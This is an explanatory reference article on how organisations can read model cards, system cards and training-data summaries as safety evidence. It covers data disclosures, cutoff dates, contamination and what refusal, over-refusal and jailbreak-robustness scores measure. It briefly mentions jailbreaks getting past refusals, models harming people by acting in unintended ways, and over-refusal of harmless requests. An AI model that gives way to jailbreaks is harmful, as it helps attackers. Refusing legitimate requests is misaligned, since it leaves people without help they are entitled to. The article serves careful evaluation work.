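# Reading model cards as safety evidence when choosing a language model

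## What model cards are and who reads them

A model card is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes the model, its intended uses, how the developer tested it and its limits. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually publish one when they release a model. Researchers proposed the format in 2018 for much smaller systems. Cards for the most capable models are now often called "system cards" and can run to hundreds of pages.

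Organisations read these documents when they choose a model. A housing charity that wants an assistant for its tenants, for example, can try a few candidates for an afternoon and compare prices. But it cannot inspect the training data, and it has no staff who could test whether a model would help someone make a poison or break into a computer. The charity has only what the developers publish on those questions. The word *buyer* covers anyone in this position, even if they pay nothing, because some capable models are free to download. The buyer needs to know about the *deployed service*, meaning the model as users meet it, with its standing instructions, filters, tools, settings and host, but much of what developers publish concerns the model alone.

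### Four kinds of document

A *model card* in the strict sense describes one model, and a buyer reads it to learn what the model is and what it is suited to. According to Google's *Explore a model card*, a card usually includes a summary of the model's architecture, inputs and outputs; its intended uses and limitations; the hardware and software used to train it; and the evaluation methods and results.

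A *system card* covers a model together with the safeguards and products around it, and buyers need to know how all of these behave together. Meta published its first one in February 2022, for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta argued that the same image classifier can help flag harmful content or recommend posts, so describing the classifier alone doesn't fully describe the product.

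Buyers read a *safety report* for the developer's overall judgement of risk, sometimes across several models, and the argument for it. In its Risk Report of August 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways. The company raised the estimate from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, according to a later summary (Anthropic, 2026).

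A *safety framework* is a standing policy in which the developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability and commits to safeguards for models that cross them. A buyer can read it to see what the developer has promised. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Meta followed with its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025, and Tom's Guide covered it in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

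A buyer may need to read the developer's safety framework to understand a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The card briefly explains the term, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the level.

Developers use the names loosely. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" in its documentation. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprints of Trust* that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose. Google mostly uses "model card". In *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the AI Research Center (2026) advises reviewers to ignore the label and establish whether each claim concerns the model, the assembled system, or one particular test. This is sound advice because a single document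 often mixes all three.

### From a two-page record to a system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the format with single-task models in mind, such as those that recognise faces or score comments. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after companies had deployed the systems. The proposed remedy was a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

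The quantitative section was central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, with confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people, a difference that an average over everyone would have hidden. A second sample card compared two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. The early version performed poorly on comments that contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so readers could not use one version's card to judge the other.

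The paper lists a wide range of readers, including engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by a model's decisions. It also warns that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon.

A general-purpose language model fits this template badly. It has no single task with a right answer, and many worries about it concern what a person could do with its help. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original format has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Developers filled that gap in their own ways and at growing length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers areas from biological weapons to the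 model's own welfare. The card for the previous version was 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These documents also change after publication, so a buyer should note the date of the copy they relied on. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

Few buyers will read a 200-page model card. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) proposed short, plain-language cards for policymakers, and Anthropic now publishes a summary of each of its system cards. Cards of any length remain hard to compare. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) complained that they vary so much in breadth and depth that readers struggle to tell whether a developer is withholding information or does not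 have it. Some developers are now legally required to publish them, but there is still no common format.

### Three ways of obtaining a model

How much of a model card applies to a buyer depends on how the buyer gets the model, because that determines who supplies the *safeguards*. Safeguards are any measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, input and output filters, account checks, and monitoring.

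The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own service, either an app or an API (the interface through which a customer's software calls the model). The service includes the developer's safeguards, but these can vary by customer. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. A model can also behave differently in the app and through the API. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views 60.2% of the time in the company's app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions, and 41.4% of the time through the API without them. Buyers who build on the API have to write such instructions themselves.

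A cloud host is a company that runs other developers' models on its own machines and sells access. Some models are available both from their developer and through a host. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, lists Amazon's cloud alongside OpenAI's own service. When a buyer uses a host, responsibility is divided between the host and the developer, and the buyer has to find out who is responsible for what. For Llama 4, a family of models from Meta, neither Microsoft's notice nor NVIDIA's promises that the host filters anything. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, an entry in its cloud catalogue, repeats Meta's advice that developers should deploy protective filters themselves. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page says that the chipmaker neither owns nor developed the model, calls trustworthy AI a "shared responsibility", and tells customers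 to make sure that the model meets their industry's requirements.

A buyer can use an *open-weight model* without a host, because anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them. The download includes the behaviour that the developer trained into the model, although further training can undo it. The buyer must supply every other safeguard. Meta offers a companion model, Llama Guard 4, to help with this. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it is a classifier with 12 billion parameters that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and names the category of any violation. The buyer has to install it, run it and decide what happens when it labels something unsafe. In *Public Safety*, part of its report on open weights, NTIA judged that the protections available to closed models might be significantly stronger, but conceded that nobody yet knew much about how well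 the different safeguards work.

### Meta's Llama 4 card, heading by heading

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, and newer models have long since surpassed it. Its model card is still a useful example because it is short enough to read in one sitting and has most of the parts that a buyer will find in other cards. Meta keeps the original in its public code repository, and NVIDIA reprints the text for its customers.

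Meta introduces two models, Scout and Maverick, under "Model Information". Both accept text and images. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses 17 billion at a time. A table lists the sources of the training data and the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the data contain little or nothing.

The "Intended Use" section covers commercial and research work in twelve languages. Meta rules out illegal uses and anything its licence or Acceptable Use Policy forbids. It also says it tested image understanding with no more than five images at once, and that developers who use more are responsible for further testing. Specific limits like this are among the most useful lines in any card because a buyer can quickly check them against a planned service.

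"Hardware and Software" lists the computing time for training, 7.38 million GPU hours, and the estimated emissions, 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. "Training Data" is two short paragraphs. "Benchmarks" is the most quantitative part, with eighteen rows of scores on knowledge, reasoning, coding, language and image tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Scout scored 57.2 and Maverick 69.8. Meta compares the scores only with those of its own earlier models and gives no margins of error. It ran all the tests at 16-bit precision, so the card has no scores for the compressed versions offered under "Quantization", which need less hardware.

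"Safeguards" is the longest part, and it contains no safety score. Meta says it trained the model on a mix of human-written and synthetic safety data and put "a great emphasis" on reducing refusals of harmless requests, but it gives no refusal rate before or after. It also says that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. Some of Meta's tests covered Llama models combined with Llama Guard 3, a system that a buyer who downloads only the model will not have. A passage on red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave, lists the specialists' fields but not what they found.

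Three paragraphs on "critical risks" follow. The one on CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials) describes expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase the ability of malicious actors to plan or carry out attacks. The heading names all five kinds of material, but the evaluations Meta describes concern chemical and biological weapons. On child safety, Meta reports that it filtered the training data, had experts assess whether the model could produce harmful output, and used the findings in further training. On enabling cyber attacks, Meta identified the capabilities an attacker would need, including automating attacks and finding and exploiting security flaws, and built challenges to test for them.

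In each case, Meta describes a serious question and a sensible way of answering it, but doesn't give the answer. Meta does not say whether Llama 4 helped would-be attackers, how much it helped, or how it compared with other models on the same cyber challenges. The card ends with "Considerations and Limitations", where Meta concedes that no testing could cover every scenario and tells developers to run their own safety tests before deploying anything.

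### A scale for statements of evidence

A buyer comparing several cards needs a quick way to distinguish a description of a test from a result. The scale below is specific to this reference, and no developer or standards body uses it. The right-hand column shows how a developer might report the same imaginary test at each level.

| Level | What the reader gets | The same imaginary test at each level |
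|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The card has no mention of weapons |
| 1 | A test described | "We tested whether the model refuses requests for help with weapons" |
| 2 | An outcome in words | "The model refused nearly all of them" |
| 3 | A number | "The model refused 97%" |
| 4 | A number with method and uncertainty | "The model refused 97% of 500 requests written by specialists, with filters off (95% confidence interval: 95% to 98%)" |
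| 5 | Confirmation by outsiders | An independent institute repeats the test and gets a similar figure |

All three of Meta's critical-risk paragraphs are at level 1. The card doesn't mention Meta's Frontier AI Framework, under which, as Tom's Guide reported, Meta considers systems it classes as "high risk" or "critical risk" too dangerous to release in their present state. Meta released Llama 4, so it presumably judged the model to fall below those classifications. That inference is reasonable, but readers can't tell from it how narrowly the model passed or what the evaluators saw.

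Other developers' statements fall elsewhere on the scale. When Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, they had no safety result to enter, which is level 0. For OLMo 2, they could enter one safety score, 80.6, but no metric, which is level 3. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of functionally replacing rare experts in weapons development is level 2, an outcome stated in words, although the company backs it with pages of separate test results. OpenAI reaches level 4 with a table of how often Astra resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI explains where the prompts came from, notes that the production filters were off, and gives 95% confidence intervals. Level 5 is rare, but Anthropic comes near it on automated AI research, reporting that tests by METR, an independent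 evaluator, agreed with its own assessment of low risk. A buyer who reads only the card has only Anthropic's word for that agreement.

The levels apply to individual statements, so one card can contain statements at several levels. Llama 4's benchmark scores, for example, are at level 3. The levels measure how much a developer has disclosed, not how good the results are. A refusal rate of 40% with a careful method and a confidence interval would be at level 4, even though it would be a reason to look for another model.

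## What cards say about training data and cutoff dates

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *post-training*, developers use a smaller set of examples and ratings to turn the model into an assistant. The housing charity has practical reasons to ask what data went into both. The model might repeat personal details about real people. Tenants' conversations might end up in the training data of a later model. The developer might have used material without permission, or included too little Polish text for the model to help a Polish-speaking tenant. The data also end at a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later changes in housing law unless someone supplies it.

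### The data statements of four models

Most developers cover training data and cutoff dates in a paragraph or less. Meta's statement for Llama 4, which NVIDIA reprints, is a few lines long. OpenAI's Astra system card covers the sources and filtering of the data in one sentence. Anthropic's online summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a lower-cost model released in September 2026, has a short paragraph. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has the longest of the four statements.

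| | Llama 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Public posts from Instagram and Facebook | Filtering "to reduce personal information" | No mention beyond user data | No mention beyond user data |
| Users' own data | Conversations with Meta AI | No mention | "May" include feedback, bug reports and data that users have permitted | Data from users of Google products, and conversations with the model |
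| Licensing | Some licensed data, no names | No mention | "Private datasets", no mention of licences | Some commercially licensed data, no names |
| Languages | 200 in training, 12 supported | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Filtering | For child safety and in fine-tuning data | A "data processing pipeline" | Deduplication and classification | Deduplication, quality, safety, website opt-outs |
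| Amount | About 40 trillion tokens (Scout) and 22 trillion (Maverick) | No mention | No mention | No mention |

A buyer can safely assume that all four models have learned from some personal data, even if a card makes "no mention" of it. Any large collection of web pages includes staff directories, court reports and forum posts under people's real names. OpenAI promises only to reduce personal information, and Anthropic says in a separate privacy note that it trains its models not to repeat personal data "incidentally captured" in training. A buyer can't tell from these statements how much personal data the models learned from, or how easily a user could get it out. The charity could run a small check by asking each candidate model about a few staff members who have agreed to it.

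Small differences in how model cards describe users' data are hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 5.5's data "may also include" user feedback, bug reports and anything users have explicitly permitted. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it lists the same material without "may", and for Claude Opus 5.5 it writes only "user data". The differences could reflect three different practices or only different wording. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude 4 was more specific. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, quotes that card, which dated the web data to March 2025 and listed paid contractors, data-labelling services and users who had opted in. Google DeepMind says its use of customer data follows its terms of service and users' settings, but it doesn't name the products, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave it no points on that question.

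These statements describe data the developer has already used. Whether the tenants' conversations will help train the next model depends on the contract and account settings, which can differ between a free app and a paid API.

Buyers are most likely to read too much into phrases about licensing. "Publicly available" means that the developer could access the material, but much of what anyone can read online is under copyright. "Licensed" applies to an unstated part of the data. Outsiders can't tell from any of the four statements what share of the data the developer paid for or whom it paid. A buyer worried about copyright claims will learn more from the contract, which may state whether the developer would cover the costs of a claim.

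Only Meta gives useful information about languages. It trained Llama 4 on 200 languages but supports twelve, and it treats use in any other language as out of scope unless a developer fine-tunes the model and takes responsibility for the result. Polish isn't one of the twelve, though the charity might still find that Llama 4 writes it decently.

### Following Gemini 3.8 Flash back to its data

The table has a column for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, because the cards for later Flash models in the series don't describe their data. A buyer who opens Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) will read, under "Training Dataset", that the model builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash and that more information is in that model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has the same sentence but refers to 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers to 3.5 Flash, and Google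 DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers to 3 Flash. The entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) names the wrong model, "Gemini 3 Pro Image", but points to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which has two paragraphs about data.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the 3.8 Flash card to September 2, 2026 and the 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025.

Referring back to an earlier card is reasonable when the training data hasn't changed, but here it has. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3 Pro a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 and Gemini 3.8 Flash one of March 2026, so it must have added newer data, yet none of the six cards describes the addition. One clue is in the card for a robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, where Google DeepMind (2026) writes that it trained the model on "Gemini 3.5 training datasets" and refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for details. On training data,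 however, that card only refers back to 3 Flash.

The buyer has a description of the older data but no information about up to 14 months of newer data. Google DeepMind may have applied the same filters and the same rules on user data to both. A buyer who cares about this should ask the company.

The model card for the newer and stronger Gemini 4 Argon doesn't seem to give much more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI models in the newsletter thezvi, describes the card as "a compact 14 pages" and summarizes its data section as the usual variety of sources.

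### What "filtered" can mean

All four developers mention filtering, but the word covers several operations with different purposes, and a developer who only deleted duplicates could truthfully use it. Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document. Quality filtering removes spam and garbled text. Developers may also remove identity numbers and home addresses for privacy, pages from websites whose owners have opted out, or text about violence and weapons. They can find known illegal images by comparing files with a list of digital fingerprints. This method, called hash-matching, can't detect new images.

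For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions deduplication and "classification". Deduplication isn't a safety measure, and classification only means that software sorted the documents into groups, which could serve any of these purposes. Google DeepMind is more specific. It names pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material among the content it filters, but says it does so "on a case-by-case basis".

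Even a clearly described filter is weak evidence without measurements of its effect. If one in 10,000 of a billion documents contains dangerous instructions, even a filter that catches 99% of those 100,000 documents leaves 1,000. That many leftover spam documents wouldn't matter, but a few containing a recipe for a nerve agent might be enough to matter. The buyer would need to know what the developer was trying to remove, how much of it the filter missed, and whether filtering changed the finished model's behavior.

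Developers can answer the last of these questions by experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed weapons-related text from the pretraining data, trained new models on the rest, and measured a 33% relative drop in accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge. Reporting that result is a level 3 statement on the evidence scale, while saying only that the data was "filtered" is level 1 at best.

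Filters can also remove material that a buyer wants. A filter that deletes sexual content may also delete advice on sexual health. Filtering affects only what the model learned in training, so the charity's assistant can still come across the same material if it can search the web or read uploaded files.

### What California and the EU require

Two laws now require developers to publish more than this. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to people in California, whether free or paid. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training data on its website. The law lists twelve items, including:

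- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a rough range
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data
- what cleaning or processing the developer did, and why
- when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI.

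The law exempts a few kinds of system, such as those made only for national security. It sets no penalty of its own and doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the form is meant to make the data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A buyer can use the completed form as a source of facts, but it is not a safety document.

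The duty began in August 2025, and enforcement followed on August 2, 2026. Kieran Maynard, who compares the published summaries, says models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 4 is one of them. Compliance among newer models is uneven. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries the group has found and 46 models it believes should have one but don't, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The group calls this analysis preliminary and notes that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and that providers risk fines.

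The same researchers grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Small open projects do best. Pleias, for example, got A+ on both measures for two of its models. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

Even a summary with those grades adds a lot to a one-sentence card. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and describes the data as multilingual with strong English coverage. OpenAI also says it generated some of the training data with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and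 with models from other companies.

The answers on user data show why a buyer should read the whole form. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it trained on people's interactions with "the AI model", but that model is Astra, which the public couldn't use until OpenAI released it. In answer to the next question, about its other products, OpenAI ticked "Yes" and explained that it may use individuals' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings.

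The summary also gives more detail about what "filtered" means. OpenAI says its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages not to visit. It used a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. It says its methods for removing illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. The summary still gives no figure for how much any of these removed.

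Other answers are evasive. OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, and described "broad partnerships". It listed types of website in the field for the most relevant domain names. It gave the crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either the earliest pages come from someone else's crawl or the dates refer to something other than collection.

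Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) adds less. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and confirms that Google trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps, which the card leaves vague. But in the space for a list of large public datasets, Google names none and writes that its datasets cover "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Maynard found that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, so a blank in a comparison means "not stated" and shouldn't count as "No".

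Anthropic also publishes these forms, including the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5 is on none of the AI Accountability Lab's lists, so a buyer considering it should ask Anthropic whether a summary exists.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

A model has at least four dates that matter to a buyer, and cards seldom give them all. The *end of the pretraining data* is the date of the newest material in the main training collection. The *stated cutoff* is the date the developer publishes as the limit of the model's knowledge. The *effective cutoff* is the date when the model's knowledge of a particular subject actually ends, so it can vary by subject. The *release date* is when the model became available to use.

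| | Llama 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining data | August 2024 | Not stated; web crawl to about May 2026, latest data of any kind August 6, 2026 | Not stated |
| Stated cutoff | August 2024 | April 30, 2026 | March 2026 |
| Effective cutoff | Not stated | Not stated | January 2025 in some domains |
| Release | April 5, 2025 | September 3, 2026 | September 2026 |

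OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's cutoff as April 30, more than three months before the newest data in Astra's EU summary. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. The newest data may be from post-training, such as worked examples from professionals, which teach the model how to do a task and contain little news. If so, April 30 is a fair guide to what Astra knows about the world, even though OpenAI collected data after that date.

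Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The 3.7 Flash card has the same warning, but the 3.6 Flash card, published three weeks earlier, gives the March 2026 date without it. Perhaps Google DeepMind kept Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge from pretraining and later added newer material on selected subjects. It doesn't say which domains are out of date. In those domains, the model's information was about 20 months old at release.

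This is a problem for the charity because England's Renters' Rights Act, which abolishes "no-fault" evictions, became law in October 2025, well after January 2025 but well before the stated cutoff. If housing law is one of the older domains, the model won't have any information about the Act. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, Gemini 4 Argon also has a stated cutoff of March 2026, and Google DeepMind cautions that its knowledge "may be less up to date" in some domains.

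### How to measure an effective cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff date doesn't work well, because the answer may come from its instructions. Meta's suggested instructions for Llama 4, for example, include "Your knowledge cutoff date is August 2024".

Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced a better method, and the term "effective cutoff", in *Dated Data* (2024). They used documents that change over time, mainly Wikipedia articles, and collected a version of each article from every month over several years. Then they measured how predictable each version was to a model. The standard measure is *perplexity*:

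perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. The effective cutoff for that kind of document is the month whose versions have the lowest perplexity, averaged over many articles.

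Suppose a model's average perplexity on housing law articles was 9.0 for the January 2024 versions, 8.2 for the January 2025 versions and 8.7 for the March 2026 versions. The model would predict the January 2025 text best, whatever cutoff the developer had stated. For articles on medicine or programming, the best-predicted versions could have different dates.

Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs often differed from stated ones and could be considerably earlier. They traced this to two causes in models whose training data they could inspect. New releases of Common Crawl contain a good deal of old material, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. Deduplication also tends to miss nearly identical copies, so a training set can contain many old versions of an article and only a few recent ones. Effective cutoffs are probably also earlier because people keep writing about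 an event for years, so any collection has relatively little about its final months.

Perplexity is easy to compute for an open-weight model, but many commercial services don't provide the probabilities it requires. The alternative is to ask questions whose answers change over time. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues did this in *Set the Clock* (2024) with about 20,000 questions and their correct answers for each year from 2000 to 2023. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model whose pretraining data ran into 2022, mostly gave answers that had been right in about 2019. Prompting and further training brought out more of the newer knowledge, so the model had some that it didn't use by default.

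A buyer can do a small version of this test in an hour. The charity could list 20 dated changes in housing law and benefit rates from the past two years, then ask each candidate model about them with web search turned off. The date from which a model's answers start to go wrong is its rough effective cutoff for these subjects.

### Software flaws disclosed after the cutoff

A model's outdated knowledge can make new software insecure. On December 3, 2025, the React team disclosed a critical flaw in the server code of React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An attacker could send a specially written request and run their own code on the server without logging in. Version 19.0.0, released in December 2024, had the flaw, and version 19.0.1 fixed it.

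Suppose the charity asks Gemini 3.8 Flash to build a website where tenants can report repairs. If the model's knowledge of web development runs to March 2026, its training data include about three months of discussion of the flaw, and it may well choose a repaired version. If its knowledge stops in January 2025, the newest stable version it could have learned about is 19.0.0. It might list that version among the project's components, and the site would work normally in every test the charity ran. Google DeepMind doesn't specify in its warning whether programming is one of the older domains.

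Choosing a model with a later cutoff helps only a little, because most of the code in any model's training data dates from before the flaw was public and uses the old versions. The list of safe versions also keeps changing. React's maintainers announced further flaws in the same part of the toolkit on December 11, 2025, so 19.0.1 needed replacing about a week after it came out. For protection, the charity needs an automatic check of every component against a public database of known flaws, repeated for as long as the site is running. Web search can also help. OpenAI lists it among the tools that Astra supports, but a buyer who downloads Llama 4 has to add it.

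A recent training cutoff is not evidence that a model is safe. The date doesn't affect whether the model refuses harmful requests or how well its filters work, and newer data can include newer instructions for attacks. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash have the same stated cutoff, but Google DeepMind reports that 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse on the company's multilingual safety test. The company adds that when its staff reviewed such losses by hand, most were false alarms or not serious.

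### Test questions published before the cutoff

If a test's questions and answers were online before the developer finished collecting data, the model may have seen them in training, so a high score could reflect memory more than ability. Researchers call this *contamination*.

Llama 4's card includes one test published before the model's August 2024 cutoff and one that uses only problems from after it. Researchers published GPQA, the set of science questions from which GPQA Diamond comes, in November 2023. They asked people not to post the questions online in plain text, which lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, attaches a date to each problem, and Meta used only those from October 1, 2024 to February 1, 2025.

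Llama 4 Scout beat the older Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, 57.2 to 50.5, but was slightly behind on the newer programming problems in LiveCodeBench, 32.8 to 33.3. This difference doesn't prove contamination, because the tests measure different skills and Scout may have improved more at science. But a buyer who wants a coding assistant should give more weight to the LiveCodeBench result, because it measures coding and the problems can't have been in the pretraining data.

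A test published after a model's stated cutoff could still be in its training data. Meta's August 2024 date applies only to the pretraining data. The company gives no date for the post-training data, which it could have gathered up to the release in April 2025. Similarly, a test published in June 2026 would come after Astra's stated cutoff but before August 6, when OpenAI was still collecting some of the model's data. A buyer checking for contamination needs the last day of data collection, which is more likely to be in an EU summary than in a card.

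Developers are sometimes wrong about what they trained on. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first reported that the only puzzles it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, were the public training puzzles. In a correction dated November 24, 2025, it said that the training data had also included the public test puzzles. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

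A buyer can protect itself in the same way by keeping some questions private. The charity could write 30 questions based on its own casework, with the names removed, and never publish them. It should run them through an account whose conversations the developer has agreed not to use for training. Otherwise they could end up in the next model's training data.

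## What a safety score measures

A good score on a safety test can mean that a model is unable to do something harmful, that it declines to, or that it keeps declining when someone tries hard to trick it. Developers report all of these as percentages, sometimes in neighbouring tables, and a buyer can easily confuse them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating each test like a laboratory experiment and asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. In Batalis's example, picking Vientiane from a list of four cities as the capital of Laos shows less knowledge than naming it unprompted.

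### Capability, willingness and robustness

*Capability* is what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, such as finding a security flaw in a program. *Willingness* is how often it complies with requests. Two numbers measure willingness. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests the model declines, and *over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests it declines. *Robustness* is how well the safeguards hold against attacks such as jailbreaks.

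The models in this table are invented. Suppose a tester gave all of them the same tasks in online fraud.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: completes the task when nothing stops it | 8% | 85% | 85% |
| Willingness: refuses harmful requests | 60% | 99% | 99% |
| Willingness: refuses harmless requests | 2% | 25% | 3% |
| Robustness: gives way within 15 jailbreak attempts | 90% | 70% | 5% |

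Model A has the worst refusal rate, but its help is seldom useful. An attacker can get past its refusals 90% of the time, but it can do only 8% of the tasks, so the attacker gets working help about 7% of the time (0.90 × 0.08). Model B looks much safer by refusal rate, yet the same attacker would get working help from it about 60% of the time. For Model C the figure is about 4%. These estimates are rough because they assume that jailbreaks work equally well on easy and difficult tasks.

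The housing charity would also notice that Model B often refuses legitimate questions. A tenant who wants to avoid scams and asks how scammers pose as landlords has a fair chance of getting no answer.

Model A is safe only while its capability is low. If its developer raised that capability to 85% without changing the safeguards, the attacker's score would rise from 7% to more than 75%. For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards.

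Some tests mix these quantities. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capability and the computing power used to train it. A better score on such a benchmark may only mean that the model is more capable.

Measures of willingness also go by several names. OpenAI's main measure for GPT-6 Astra is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" for conversations about disordered eating, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.64% on it through the API. A model can pass either test by giving a useful and safe answer, so neither number is a refusal rate.

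*Building strong safety evaluations*, which Anthropic published on November 13, 2026, argues that a safety evaluation should test whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail to direct anyone to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as calling such a refusal "itself, a failure". This matters to the charity because some tenants who write to it about eviction will be in distress.

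### No failures in 300 requests

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, on 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote. The model handled all 300 safely. A model that fails occasionally could also achieve this result, so it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of such requests. The chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a surprise, meaning something that would happen less than 5% of the time:

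(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

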